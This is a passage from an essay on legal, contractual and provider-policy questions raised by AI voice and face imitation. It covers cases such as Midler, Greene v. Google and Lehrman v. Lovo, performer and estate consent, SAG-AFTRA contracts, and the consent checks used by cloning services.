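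Hiring an actor is a good answer to an accusation of cloning, but only a partial answer to one of imitation, since Ford's agency also hired a singer in *Midler*. It matters why the company picked that actor and what it asked for. If Google chose a man because he sounded like Greene, or coached him towards Greene's delivery, the case looks like *Midler*, except that Google then made an AI voice from the performance. If it wanted a friendly, conversational voice and the man already talked that way, it is difficult to see what Google took from Greene. Greene's lawyers seem to have anticipated this. In *Greene v. Google* (Boies Schiller Flexner, 2026), they allege both that Google trained on his voice and that it deliberately made the host sound like him, whatever technical means it used.

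The surrounding facts are worse for OpenAI than for Google, because Altman approached Johansson and later posted "her", but better for OpenAI than for Ford. OpenAI says it cast the actress behind Sky before anyone there contacted Johansson, and casting records that The Washington Post described in May 2024 support this. Ford's agency looked for a sound-alike only after Midler's agent had refused. Greene's lawyers point to his fame and to Google's access to years of his broadcasts, which shows that Google could have copied him but is weak evidence that it wanted to.

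### Natural and accidental resemblance

There is a strong argument for not restricting performers whose natural voices sound like a celebrity's. They did not choose their voices, and under a rule against sounding like someone famous, they would lose work whenever a person with a similar voice became a star. Johansson's dispute with OpenAI over the Sky voice also affected the actress who recorded it, who lost a role when OpenAI withdrew the voice.

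The argument protects the performer better than it protects the producer. Barbara Reynolds's resemblance to Onassis was natural, but Dior still could not use it to suggest that Onassis was in the advertisement. The same approach would let an actor with a naturally Johansson-like voice read audiobooks or narrate documentaries under her own name. It would give much less protection to a company that cast her for the resemblance, withheld her name and hinted at *Her*. Even if the TikTok uploader did train the software on a friend's voice, the uploader published the result under the name of Tsuda's best-known character.

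Both *Midler* and the Tokyo ruling depend on intention, so an accidental likeness should normally fall outside them. But once listeners start naming someone, the producer knows about the resemblance and has to decide what to do with it. Haven chose to exploit the likeness, however it arose, when it put Jorja Smith's name in a hashtag for "I Run".

The case is harder when a producer learns of the resemblance and carries on. Greene's lawyers say that the disputed voice was still NotebookLM's default when he sued. Knowing about the resemblance should probably not be enough to count as using someone's identity if the voice is an actor's own and the marketing doesn't draw on the likeness. Otherwise, anyone famous could remove a rival from the market by complaining. But if software created the resemblance, the producer can usually change it with little harm to any performer, and so has less excuse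 for keeping it.

### What counts as evidence, and how far to trust it

The three AI disputes have produced similar kinds of evidence, with very different strengths.

| Evidence | Tsuda | Greene | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the audience heard | Frequent comments on the likeness | Messages from friends and colleagues; a reviewer who named him | Johansson and many users heard her voice |
| Acoustic comparison | Analysis submitted by his lawyers | A score of 53 to 60 on a scale from −100 to 100 | An independent comparison with other actresses |
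| Instructions | Uploader said the AI learned from a friend | Google says it hired an actor | OpenAI says an actress used her natural voice |
| Marketing | Account named after his character | Nothing that named him | Altman's "her" post |

Audience comments come closest to the question a court asks, and they are easy to collect. But people influence each other. Once the top comment under a video names an actor, later viewers will listen for that actor, and viewers of an account called "Nanami" know whom to expect before the narrator speaks. It also matters whether someone recognised the person or only the style. Boies Schiller Flexner quote two reviews of NotebookLM to show that listeners recognised Greene. One, from the journalism institute Poynter, says the voice sounded "eerily like" him. The other says the podcast has the flow of a typical NPR explainer, which could describe dozens of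 presenters.

Acoustic comparison may not settle whose voice was used, although it looks more objective. Greene's lawyers went to a voice recognition company, which compared the NotebookLM host with recordings of his programmes. The host scored 53 to 60 on the company's scale, where any score above 50 is "relatively high" evidence that two samples come from the same speaker. The score is not a probability, and it is only just above a threshold the company set itself. The company's chief executive concluded that Google had trained on Greene's voice, but a similarity score can't establish that, because a stranger who happened to sound like him would score well too.

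The company also checked other NPR hosts and found little or no similarity, which makes it less likely that the software was just detecting a public-radio speaking style. Comparing the synthetic host with the actor Google says it hired would be more useful. If his ordinary speech matches the synthetic host better than Greene's does, Google's account becomes much more believable.

In 2024 NPR asked researchers at Arizona State University to compare OpenAI's Sky voice with the voices of about 600 actresses. Scarlett Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98 per cent of the others, but some of the software rated other actresses, including Anne Hathaway, as closer still. The resemblance was therefore real but not unique to her. Such measurements don't establish whether people would recognise the voice as hers, since a skilled impression may score badly and still convince everyone. The face-recognition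 scores that developers use to train face swappers have the same limitation.

Prompts, casting briefs and emails are the best evidence of intention. The instruction to sound like Midler's record badly damaged Ford's case, and a celebrity's name in a prompt would do the same today. A prompt that names nobody proves much less, because a user can upload a voice sample without typing a name, or generate twenty versions and keep the one that sounds like a celebrity. The accused party also tends to hold these records, and can delete them or show only the helpful ones.

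Marketing is the strongest evidence that someone exploited a likeness. An account name or hashtag is public and dated, and the person who chose it will find it hard to explain away. It is weaker evidence that the likeness exists, since a hashtag can persuade people to hear a resemblance they would otherwise have missed. Marketing that doesn't name the person doesn't rule out exploitation either, as Ford's commercial never mentioned Midler. Altman's post is ambiguous because it may have referred to Johansson or to a well-known film about talking to a computer.

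Before publishing, a producer can test whether listeners recognize a real person in the clip. The producer can remove the title and caption, mix the clip with several others, and play them all to people who know the work of the person it might resemble. The question should be "Who is this?" because "Does this sound like her?" gives the answer away. For a hybrid recording, it is worth repeating the test with the performer's unconverted take. If listeners name the celebrity both times, the resemblance probably comes from the performer. If they name the celebrity only after the conversion, the software created the resemblance, and a producer who publishes the clip anyway can no longer call it accidental.

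## Getting consent from the performer and the person imitated

If an audience would recognise a real person in a hybrid recording, the producer needs that person to license their face or voice, and needs the performer to agree to have their acting, singing or speech presented as somebody else's. Neither can consent for the other. Miles Fisher could not license Tom Cruise's face, and a star who licenses their face to a studio can't consent for the stunt double whose face it will cover.

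The performer usually has less legal protection than the person imitated. The right of publicity protects people whom the audience can recognise, and identity transfer removes most of what would make the performer recognisable. The performer's protection therefore comes mainly from whatever they signed.

### Randy Travis and James DuPré

The country singer Randy Travis had a stroke in 2013 that left him barely able to speak or sing. In May 2024 Warner Music Nashville released "Where That Came From", a new song in his voice. James DuPré, a younger country singer who had toured performing Travis's hits, sang it. Kyle Lehning, Travis's long-time producer, recorded DuPré and converted the vocal with software trained on 42 isolated vocal tracks from Travis's earlier records.

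Travis and his wife Mary agreed to the project, and DuPré knew whose voice would replace his, so both men had consented. Press coverage named DuPré when the song came out. But Travis can say only a few words, and Mary usually speaks for him in public. A producer in that position would do well to film the singer approving the finished recording, as well as getting a signed licence.

DuPré's contract isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether he earns royalties or how his unconverted takes may be used. In principle, someone could use those takes to put the same performance into a third singer's voice or to train an AI copy of DuPré's own voice.

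### What the two agreements should settle

The two agreements cover much the same headings, but the performer and the person imitated have different things to protect.

| Term | Person imitated | Performer |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Which recording and audience, and whether it may advertise anything | Whose face or voice will replace theirs, and in what kind of work |
| Duration | An end date, and deletion of the face or voice model | How long the producer may keep the raw takes |
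| Scripts | Approval of the words, or subjects to avoid | A right to refuse lines written after they agreed |
| Training | Whether the recordings may train a model, and who may use it | Whether the takes may train any model |
| Reuse | Fresh consent for a sequel, translation or advertisement | Fresh consent before the same performance drives another likeness |
| Pay | A fee, with more for each new use | A session fee, with more for each new likeness |
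| Disclosure | How the credits describe their part | A credit, or a right to stay anonymous |
| Sale or bankruptcy | Who may take over the model | Who may take over the takes |

Most of the other terms depend on the first, which sets out the permitted uses. Someone who permits "any purpose in any media" can't tell whether they have agreed to a film or a chatbot, so they can't judge the fee or the risk. It is also hard to argue later that the producer exceeded that permission.

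Script approval works well for a film or a song, where the words exist before the recording. It can't work the same way for a system that writes its own lines while talking to the public, so the agreement for such a system needs to limit subjects and language and give somebody the power to switch the voice off.

An end date on consent is hard to enforce once a developer has trained a general model on the voice, because removing one person's influence from such a model is difficult. It is easier to enforce if the producer makes a separate model for each person and promises to delete it. The law on training is also unsettled. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the two companies were asking federal judges to dismiss lawsuits by book narrators and others who say the companies used their voices to develop AI.

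Reuse of performance data matters most to the performer. A studio that saved the movement code from an animation system could keep reusing one afternoon's acting, and it isn't clear that a fee for the afternoon covers that reuse.

Performers may also want a say in what the producer tells the public, since some will want a credit and others will prefer to stay anonymous. A confidentiality clause seems reasonable if it doesn't stop the performer from correcting a false statement about who performed.

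### *Lehrman v. Lovo*

Lovo, a company from Berkeley, California, sold software that reads text aloud in cloned voices. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, voice actors in New York, sold Lovo recordings through Fiverr, an online freelance marketplace. In *Opinion and Order*, Judge Oetken (2025) recounts the allegations in their lawsuit, which he had to assume were true because Lovo was asking him to dismiss the case before trial.

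In October 2019 a Fiverr user called "tomlsg" approached Sage. The actors say this was Tom Lee, one of Lovo's founders. Sage asked what the recordings were for, and he said they were test scripts for radio advertisements, for internal use only. She asked again about broadcasting and got the same answer. He paid her $400.

In May 2020 an anonymous user, whom Lovo's lawyers later identified as an employee, hired Lehrman for "research purposes only". Before Lehrman delivered the recordings, he asked for and received a guarantee that the company would not use the scripts for anything else, and confirmation that it would not rearrange them. He earned $1,200.

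Three years later the two actors listened to an episode of the podcast *Deadline Strike Talk* and heard a narrator who sounded identical to Lehrman. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had worked on the podcast, confirmed that the narration came from a paid Lovo subscription. Lovo was selling Lehrman's voice as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman". It had also played investors part of one of Sage's real recordings next to the clone, to show how close the copy was. Lovo told the actors' lawyers that it had made both voices from the Fiverr recordings and that this was "fully permissioned". It also said it had withdrawn the voices after negligible sales. The actors say that both stayed on the platform, and that Kyle Snow was the software's default voice.

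They sued in May 2024. On 10 July 2025 Oetken let some of their claims go ahead and dismissed others.

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived | The Fiverr messages set limits on use |
| New York Civil Rights Law | Survived | A clone counts as a person's "voice", whose commercial use needs written consent |
| New York consumer protection law | Survived | Lovo promised subscribers commercial rights that it apparently lacked |
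| Copyright in Sage's own recording | Survived | Lovo used the actual recording to promote itself |
| Copyright, for training the software | Failed, with permission to try again | The complaint never explained how training works |
| Copyright, for the cloned speech | Failed | Copyright doesn't cover a new recording that only imitates a voice |
| Federal trademark law | Failed | The voices were the service on sale, not a sign of who was selling it |
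| Fraud | Failed | It repeated the contract claim and showed no loss of a kind that New York law compensates |
| Conversion, unjust enrichment and unfair competition | Failed | The Civil Rights Law displaces them |

The contract claim depended on a few chat messages. Fiverr's standard terms gave buyers of voice-overs "basic rights" to use a recording forever and for any purpose except commercials. Lovo had not bought the extra rights for advertising, but it argued that the standard terms let it train its software. Oetken found it plausible that the messages overrode those terms and allowed only academic research in Lehrman's case and test scripts in Sage's. He also rejected Lovo's argument that the messages could not bind it because its staff had used screen names. Without the two actors' questions, the broad default licence would have been much harder to get round.

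Lovo also argued that a provision New York added to the Civil Rights Law in 2021, on digital replicas of dead performers, implied that the law didn't protect living people from such replicas. Oetken disagreed, partly because New York's highest court had already accepted that a computer-made image could count as a living person's portrait. He also declined to treat the claim as too late under the law's one-year limit, since the software kept producing new speech in the actors' voices.

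Lovo's promise to its customers matters to anyone who uses a stock AI voice. Oetken wrote that subscribers could themselves be liable under New York law, because the actors had never given written consent. A producer who picks "Kyle Snow" from a menu has a licence from the software company, but that licence is only as good as the company's own agreement with the man behind the voice.

The actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025, and Lovo again asked the court to dismiss the part about training. The judge never ruled on that request. Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy on 27 May 2026, according to its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026). In Chapter 7, a trustee sells what the company owns to pay its creditors, and the filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company. Oetken stayed the case the next day and cancelled a hearing set for 16 June, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's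 *Berkeley-based AI company Lovo files for bankruptcy* (2026). Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, as Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports. The liabilities estimate can hardly include what a class of voice actors might win. No later ruling appears to have become public by December 2026.

Lehrman and Sage did most of what a careful freelancer could do. They asked about the intended use, got the answers in writing and sued within a year of finding out. They may still recover very little. The bankruptcy also leaves it unclear who gets the voice models, if Lovo still has them, because the filing bars anyone from taking control of the company's property. A clause requiring deletion of the model if the company stops trading would at least give an actor an argument to make to the trustee, though the trustee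 might contest it.

### Union contracts

SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, has made several of these terms standard. Its members ratified a new contract with the film and television studios in 2026, with 91.4 per cent in favour according to Screen Daily. The contract runs from July 2026 to June 2030. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), which agents received in May, describes the changes to the rules on digital replicas.

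A studio can now build a replica from footage it has already shot, without scanning the actor, and the contract makes clear that the same protections apply. Studios may use a replica to change a performance without asking the actor again, as long as they stay within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". "Scripted" now refers only to a script the actor had received by the last day they performed the scene, so a studio can't write new lines afterwards and use them to justify a change.

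Some replicas come from outside the production, such as one that an actor has already made of themselves. The old contract left the fee for using these to negotiation. The new one sets an actor's daily rate as the minimum and adds residuals where a live actor would have earned them. Residuals are the payments actors get when a work is shown again. Studios will also need consent to use a replica to dub an actor into another language, but only for productions that start filming on or after 1 July 2027.

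Other terms cover the replica afterwards. Studios must limit access to people with a legitimate business need, and they can't use a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work. A studio that sells a replica remains responsible for it unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the same obligations in writing. Lehrman and Sage had no protection like this rule on sales.

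The contract protects actors less when films are used to train AI. A studio that sells an outside company the right to train a commercial AI system on its films has to notify the union and, if asked, meet to discuss the deal. That clause doesn't let individual actors in the films block the deal, and it doesn't cover a studio that trains its own system. A studio must also have a business reason for asking to scan an actor, but it doesn't have to volunteer the reason.

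Consent given at hiring may not be very free. In its answers to members about the 2023 screen contract, SAG-AFTRA confirmed that a producer could refuse to hire someone who would not agree to a replica. A famous actor can say no and still expect the part, but a day player probably can't.

The union's video game agreement deals with some of that pressure. Members approved it in July 2025 with 95.04 per cent of the vote, ending a strike that had lasted nearly a year, and it runs until October 2028. Technology Law's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* explains that the performer must consent by signing a separate document or rider with a "reasonably specific description" of the use, including whether the replica will generate speech live and whether it will involve material such as slurs. For most uses, an employer can't collect consent for future games when it first hires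 the actor. The employer pays by the line, counted as about ten words, and has to report within 90 days of release which characters used a replica and how it calculated the pay.

The video game agreement also covers replicas that a studio makes by typing a performer's name into an AI generator, although the law firm Davis+Gilbert notes that the parties can still negotiate the fee. For advertisements, the union's 2025 contract requires 48 hours' notice before work that will create or use a replica, or less if the performer is hired less than 48 hours before the work, according to DLA Piper (2025).

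These rules mainly protect the person imitated. They are much less specific about an actor in DuPré's position, whose performance is kept but given another person's voice. The game agreement treats pitch adjustment as ordinary processing that needs no special consent, so people could dispute whether a light voice conversion needs it. An actor whose voice or face will be replaced should therefore negotiate credit, reuse and extra pay directly.

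### California's AB 2602

California's AB 2602 applies to performers whether or not they belong to a union. Since 1 January 2025 it has made some contract terms unenforceable for new performances by a digital replica. A term fails if it meets all of these conditions:

- It lets a replica do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
- It doesn't include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
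- The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica licence nor a union agreement that expressly covers replicas.

A term is unenforceable only if it meets every condition, so a vague clause can survive if a lawyer negotiated it and the signed contract states the commercial terms clearly. The law therefore protects a performer who had no lawyer better than one whose lawyer gave bad advice. It also excuses a missing description of the intended use if that use fits the contract and the basic character of the original recording.

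The first condition may leave out someone like Travis. He could no longer sing, so a replica of his voice arguably didn't replace work he would otherwise have done in person. The law also does little for DuPré, because it covers replicas of the person who signs, and the recording doesn't contain a replica of him. It would have helped Lehrman and Sage more if it had covered their deals. A general permission to use recordings "for any purpose", given under a website's standard terms and without a lawyer, is close to what the law is meant to stop.

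### Darth Vader in *Fortnite*

Before he died in September 2024, James Earl Jones, the voice of Darth Vader in the *Star Wars* films, agreed to let Respeecher, a voice conversion company, use his archived recordings. In May 2025 Epic Games put an AI Vader into its video game *Fortnite* with his family's approval. Players could talk to the character, and software wrote its replies and spoke them in Jones's voice. Players soon got the character to swear and use slurs, and Epic had to issue a fix, according to PC Gamer's *SAG-AFTRA files unfair labor practice complaint against Epic*.

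SAG-AFTRA objected on behalf of the living actors who had for years matched Vader's voice in video games. In its statement, it welcomed the right of members and their estates to control digital replicas, but complained that Epic's subsidiary Llama Productions had replaced human performers without telling the union or bargaining over terms. The union filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces labour law, on 19 May 2025.

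The NLRB never decided the point. Its docket for *Llama Productions LLC* (2025) shows that it approved a request to withdraw the charge on 16 July, a week after members ratified the new game agreement. The timing suggests that the agreement removed much of the reason for the complaint, though the docket lists no reason for the withdrawal. Epic kept using the technology, and in April 2026 it let people who build their own *Fortnite* worlds add similar AI characters (Carcasole, *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite*).

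The family and the union were both entitled to their positions, because they were addressing different questions. Jones's family could decide who used his voice, but they had no authority over what Epic owed the actors who used to imitate it, and no reason to consider those actors. Letting an imitator veto the estate's decision would go too far, since copying a famous voice well doesn't give anyone a right to it. A duty to bargain seems about right where the imitators already do the work under a union contract.

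Epic could have hired a voice matcher and converted the performance, as on the Travis record. That wouldn't have worked for live conversation with millions of players, but it would suit fixed scenes, and it would let someone refuse a line before the audience heard it.

### When the person imitated is dead

In a hybrid recording of a dead person, a living performer gives the performance and can consent to their own part. The estate can consent to the use of the dead person's identity, but only where the law gives heirs that right. California's protection lasts for 70 years after death, while New York's covered only the living until the law changed in 2021. An estate can therefore often give legal consent.

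Heirs have long licensed photographs, unfinished albums and film biographies, so licensing a dead person's AI-made voice is not a complete departure. But the audience of a biography can see that an actor is playing the part, whereas a good voice conversion makes the new words seem to come from the person who died. Even an heir who knows what a parent would have enjoyed can't know what they would have said. Heirs may also profit from giving consent.

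What a person agreed to while alive is the best evidence of what they would have accepted after death. Jones chose to let others go on using his voice as Vader, so a new scripted scene for the character seems well within what he wanted. An unscripted conversation in which strangers could steer the character towards slurs is much further from it. An advertisement or a political message in Jones's own name would be further still, and we can infer nothing about either from his agreement on Vader.

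Families can also find that a producer goes beyond what they agreed to. *An Actor Died. Months Later... His Voice Came Back* (Elmarhar, 2026) describes how the voice of Alain Dorval, who dubbed Sylvester Stallone into French for decades, was recreated with AI after his death. When the AI company ElevenLabs announced in January 2025 that it was doing this for a Stallone film, Dorval's daughter, the French politician Aurore Bergé, said the family had agreed only to a trial and expected a final say before anyone used the result. Sage and Lehrman, who were alive to recognise their own voices, had the same complaint about the recordings they made for "test scripts" and "research".

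An estate's consent should be narrower than a living person's. It could reasonably cover the kind of work the person did, with a script the family has read, but it should not cover new opinions or endorsements unless the person left instructions. The credits should name the living performer, since they gave the performance.

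## Applying the tool provider's rules

Even with signed agreements from the performer and the person imitated, a producer has to follow the rules of the company whose software makes the hybrid recording. These rules are part of the user's contract with the company, and a user who breaks them can lose the account even if the law allows the recording. Following them does not give the user a right to anybody's face or voice.

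### What six providers ask for

ElevenLabs sells voice cloning and conversion. According to its *Clone your voice in every language, in minutes*, users may clone only their own voice or one they have "verified rights to use". Its *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026) covers the recordings a user uploads as well as the results, and even a failed attempt to break the policy is a violation.

Suno, the music generator behind "I Run", is stricter about voices. It rewrote much of its contract in September 2026. In ConductAtlas, an automated archive of companies' terms, *Suno Terms of Service* (2026) lists 123 altered sentences and 76 new ones. It also shows that Suno kept a rule forbidding users to build a voice model of anyone else or upload another person's voice for that purpose. The rule makes no exception for a person who has agreed. Suno's *Community Guidelines* (2025) also ban pretending to be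 someone else and misleading others. Because terms can change this much in a month, a producer should save a dated copy of the version in force on the day of the work.

Act-One, released in October 2024 by the video-generator company Runway, animates a character from an actor's performance filmed on a phone, according to SiliconANGLE's *Runway’s Act-One uses smartphone cameras to replicate facial expression motion capture*. Runway's *Usage Policy* (2026) prohibits using the "image, video, or audio of another person without their permission". This protects both people in a hybrid recording, since a producer who uploads an actor's take needs the actor's permission as well as the star's.

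HeyGen makes videos of talking avatars modelled on real people, and its *Content Moderation Policy* (2024) has the most detailed consent rules of the six. The person shown must consent explicitly and can later ask for removal. Users must keep evidence of permission to clone a voice. They also need HeyGen's written approval to clone the voice of a celebrity, public figure, political candidate or dead person, and for a dead person's voice they need documents from the rights holder. The voice rules also apply to synthetic voices designed to imitate an identifiable person, so they would cover a sound-alike made without any sample of that person's voice.

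Google's Gemini app can edit videos that users upload, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK and some US states, according to Google's *Generate videos with Gemini Apps*. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans impersonating someone "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive", though Google says it may make exceptions for artistic, documentary and educational work. The policy also bans deceiving people by claiming that a human alone made something. A producer who used Google's tools for a face swap and then promoted the result as an unaided impression would break that rule.

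OpenAI matters less here than it did a year ago. It closed its Sora video generator to web and app users on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September as the end date for developers' access (OpenAI, *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*). Field (2026), in *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, reported that the company had also dropped plans for video generation inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, still mention Sora. They also cover Prompt-to-Voice, which makes a synthetic voice from a written description, not from a performance. Customers must have express consent to reproduce a real person's voice or likeness, and must clearly disclose that the speech is AI-generated. For hybrid recordings, the likeness rule would apply mainly when a still picture made with OpenAI's tools supplies the face for another company's animation system.

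| Provider | Whose identity a user may use | Impersonation and famous people | Room for parody |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Their own, or one they have verified rights to | Blocks cloning of celebrity and other high-risk voices | Reviews each case in context, including its purpose |
| Suno | For a voice model, only their own | No pretending to be someone else | No stated exception |
| Runway | Anyone who has given permission | No impersonation | No stated exception |
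| HeyGen | Anyone who has given explicit consent | Famous voices also need HeyGen's approval | No stated exception, and no political content |
| Google | For an avatar, only the account holder | No undisclosed impersonation meant to deceive | Possible exception for artistic work |
| OpenAI | Anyone who has given express consent | No real voice or likeness without consent | No stated exception |

Chris Umé and Miles Fisher would have needed Tom Cruise's consent to make their clips of him with tools from Runway, HeyGen or OpenAI, however obvious the joke. Under Google's impersonation rule, permission would have depended on whether the account name @deeptomcruise was an explicit enough disclosure and whether they meant to deceive anyone. Umé used a free program on his own computer, so none of these rules applied to him.

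All six companies put most of the responsibility on the user. HeyGen makes users responsible for having consent to each use and for removing copies they published elsewhere if the person shown objects. OpenAI normally protects its business customers against some intellectual property claims over what its models produce, but this protection excludes Prompt-to-Voice. Neon Music reported that an earlier version of Suno's terms required users to cover the company's losses from claims over their songs. Such clauses divide the cost between the company and its customer, but they don't bind the person imitated, who signed nothing and may still have a claim against either.

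### What each check can establish

Companies back up these rules with several kinds of checks. The most direct requires the person whose voice is being copied to speak. For its higher-quality "professional" clones, which need at least 30 minutes of audio, ElevenLabs shows the user a short text to read aloud within ten seconds. Software then compares that reading with the uploaded recordings. After five failed attempts, the user has to ask staff to verify the voice manually. Suno's *Voices* describes a similar step, where software compares a spoken phrase with the user's uploaded singing and confirms that the user said the right words.

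A match is fairly good evidence that the person reading the phrase is the person in the sample, and an unpredictable phrase makes it harder to pass off an old recording as a live one. But the match is still a similarity score, with the same weakness as the score in David Greene's case against Google. A ten-second reading also doesn't show what the speaker agreed to, such as a script, an advertisement or a time limit. The voice may also be used more widely than the speaker expects. According to Suno's *Voices FAQ*, only the owner can create with a verified voice, but if the owner publishes a song with remixing switched on, other users can remix it, and the voice then appears in their songs too.

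Matching also gives the wrong result for some honest users. Randy Travis agreed to the AI version of his voice, but after his stroke he could hardly have read a phrase aloud, and his speech might not have matched his old records anyway. James Earl Jones has died, so he can't take a live check. By contrast, Kaitlin Aragon, who found that she could sound exactly like the vocal on "I Run", could pass Suno's check with her own voice and then generate songs that many listeners would take for Jorja Smith's.

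Some companies ask for a recorded statement of consent and have people review it. Synthesia, which makes AI video presenters, may reject a consent video if it shows a different person from the photograph, if it seems to be a recording of a screen, or if the speaker looks confused or coerced. A consent video establishes more than a voice match does, because the person says they agree, but it can't establish that anyone told them the truth about how their face or voice would be used. Linnea Sage, who says a buyer told her that her recordings were internal test scripts, would presumably have made an acceptable consent video.

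With a list of blocked voices, the software compares each upload with the voices of people likely to be impersonated and refuses a close match, whoever the user is. ElevenLabs says it blocks celebrities and other "high risk" voices. In January 2024 somebody used its software to make a robocall to New Hampshire voters in Joe Biden's voice, and GZERO Media reports that the company banned the account and tightened its policy on public figures the next month. A blocked list can prevent the most damaging political fakes. It doesn't protect private people, whose relatives are the usual targets of phone scams, and it also stops a producer who holds a signed licence from the celebrity.

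Reviewers and automated filters can spot nudity or violence in an upload, but they can't tell from a video alone whether the person whose face it shows agreed to that. HeyGen concedes that its automated checks don't mean it has verified or authorised every voice or use.

Companies can also trace a recording after publication. In April 2024 Mati Staniszewski, the head of ElevenLabs, told Fortune (2024) that the company could link everything its software generates to a specific account. Tracing helps with enforcement, as the robocall showed, but voters had already received the call. How reliably an account leads to a known person depends on the identity check at sign-up. Investigators also have to work out which company's software made the file, and watermarks and signed metadata can make that easier.

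### When the upload is a performance

Rules written for text prompts work poorly for hybrid recordings. A filter can refuse a prompt that contains the words "Tom Cruise", but Fisher's footage for the golf clip had nobody's name in it. A company that wants to stop such a recording has to examine the requested face or voice rather than the instructions. It also has to check both uploads, the performance and the sample of the person imitated, and most checks cover only one.

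Usually the company verifies the person imitated but relies on the user's word about the rights to the performance. For example, Google's *Create, use & manage your avatar* requires account owners to record their own face and voice, and Android Authority found that this meant reading numbers aloud and turning the head from side to side. A user could then upload a professional dancer's video and ask Gemini to replace the dancer with the avatar. Google would have good evidence that the owner of the face agreed, but its only evidence that the dancer agreed would be the user's promise to respect other people's rights.

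A company can also make the opposite mistake of checking the uploader and assuming that this covers everyone. An identity document or a selfie shows who is using the software. A singer in James DuPré's position could supply either while converting a vocal into the voice of someone who had never heard of the project. Only a check that links the sample to a consenting person helps show that the voice's owner agreed, and even then the company needs some reason to think the person understood the use.

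Some conditions also depend on what happens after the software has finished. Google's impersonation rule depends on disclosure and intent to deceive, but a caption or account name usually appears later, on another company's site. Haven put the hashtag #JorjaSmith on TikTok, not into Suno, so Suno could not have found this strongest evidence of imitation by examining the prompt or the vocal.

Providers rely a good deal on complaints to enforce their rules. According to its help page on likeness complaints, Google asks people who object to an image or video made with its Gemini app to prove their identity with a selfie and a liveness check. This verifies the person depicted, but only after somebody has made the fake. Google doesn't accept audio files, and it stops the complaint if its software indicates that Google's AI did not make the content. ElevenLabs has a separate report form for people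 who think somebody has used their voice without consent.

### The Consumer Reports test

In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, investigated how easily someone could clone a voice without permission. Its report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, covers Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. IT Brew (2025) reports that the researchers used existing audio of one of the organisation's employees, which put them in the same situation as someone who has found a recording and has no help from the speaker.

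ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify, four of the six products, let the researchers clone a voice after they ticked a box or made a similar declaration that they had the right to do so. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) adds that these four had no technical means of confirming the speaker's consent. Descript asked for a recorded consent statement and Resemble AI had a safeguard of its own, but the researchers found that neither was foolproof. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript required only a name and an email address to open an account, Claburn reported in The Register. Ticking a box does not show that the user has the right to clone a voice. Lovo asked its customers for no more than this while it was defending the lawsuit by Sage and Paul Lehrman over how it had obtained their voices.

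The Consumer Reports study was small and relied partly on information from the companies, not all of which provided it, according to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*. The study shows that unauthorised cloning was easy on four popular services, but not how often people did it or whether those services would have refused a famous voice, and it didn't cover face swaps. Consumer Reports later took the findings to a US Senate subcommittee and criticised companies for failing to require a spoken consent script or collect customers' identifying details.

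Its results describe the products as of early 2025, and some of the industry has changed since. Suno introduced its voice feature a year later with matching built in. ElevenLabs seems to have closed the gap only in part. It says professional clones require the voice check but mentions no such requirement for "instant" clones, which need one to five minutes of clean audio. Most people who have given a talk have that much audio of themselves online.

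### Models that anyone can download

None of this applies to software that runs on the user's own computer. Umé needed no account for DeepFaceLab, so nobody could check his uploads or ban him. The developer of a downloadable model can attach a licence that forbids cloning without consent, but can't see whether users comply. Before release, developers can still leave out the part of a system that copies new voices, or build in a mark that identifies the output. After release, they can't recall the copies, and skilled users can often remove a safeguard.

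A provider's contract sometimes covers uses that the provider doesn't supervise. ElevenLabs applies its policy to software that customers run on their own premises under a written agreement. ElevenLabs may not see each recording, but the customer is identifiable and has something to lose, which isn't true of someone who downloads a tool anonymously. Other companies run a service but have little interest in policing it. Haotian AI, the face-swapping product that scam call centres reportedly use, has a provider, but that has not helped the victims.

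A producer who uses a downloaded model therefore also has to do the provider's job, which means keeping a record of consent from the person imitated and testing whether listeners recognise the voice as that of someone who never agreed. It would be odd if a studio needed less evidence of consent because it chose a tool with no rules.

### How much should a provider check?

The best argument for strong checks is that the provider is the only party besides the user involved when the recording is made. The person imitated usually finds out after publication, if at all, and then has to prove it. A live voice match takes a willing speaker about a minute. ElevenLabs and Suno already run one, so the technology is not much of an obstacle. A company that uses it for its expensive clones will struggle to explain why it can't do so for the quick ones.

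Strict checks on hosted services should reduce casual abuse a good deal and organised crime rather less. Many people who would misuse a website that takes two minutes won't install and configure software to do the same thing. Some determined fraudsters will download a model instead, but that doesn't justify leaving hosted services easy to misuse.

Cost is a more serious objection. Voice matching is cheap, but paying people to read contracts and watch consent videos is expensive, and the expense would burden small companies most. Privacy is another objection, because a company has to collect faces and voices to verify them. Google deletes unused avatar recordings after three years and says it doesn't use them to identify people, but it allows human reviewers to help with safety checks and acknowledges that the data may count as biometric in some places. Using a blocked list to protect private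 people seems a poor tradeoff, because the company would need voiceprints of millions of people who had never used its product.

Strict checks can also shut out people with a legitimate reason to use the software. Someone who has lost their speech to illness may depend on a clone of their old voice, and a mistaken ban would take away their means of talking. Providers need staff to review such cases, as well as requests to use the face or voice of someone who has recently died or a celebrity who has licensed it. HeyGen's rule for dead people's voices, which requires documents and written approval, is a reasonable model, though a slow one.

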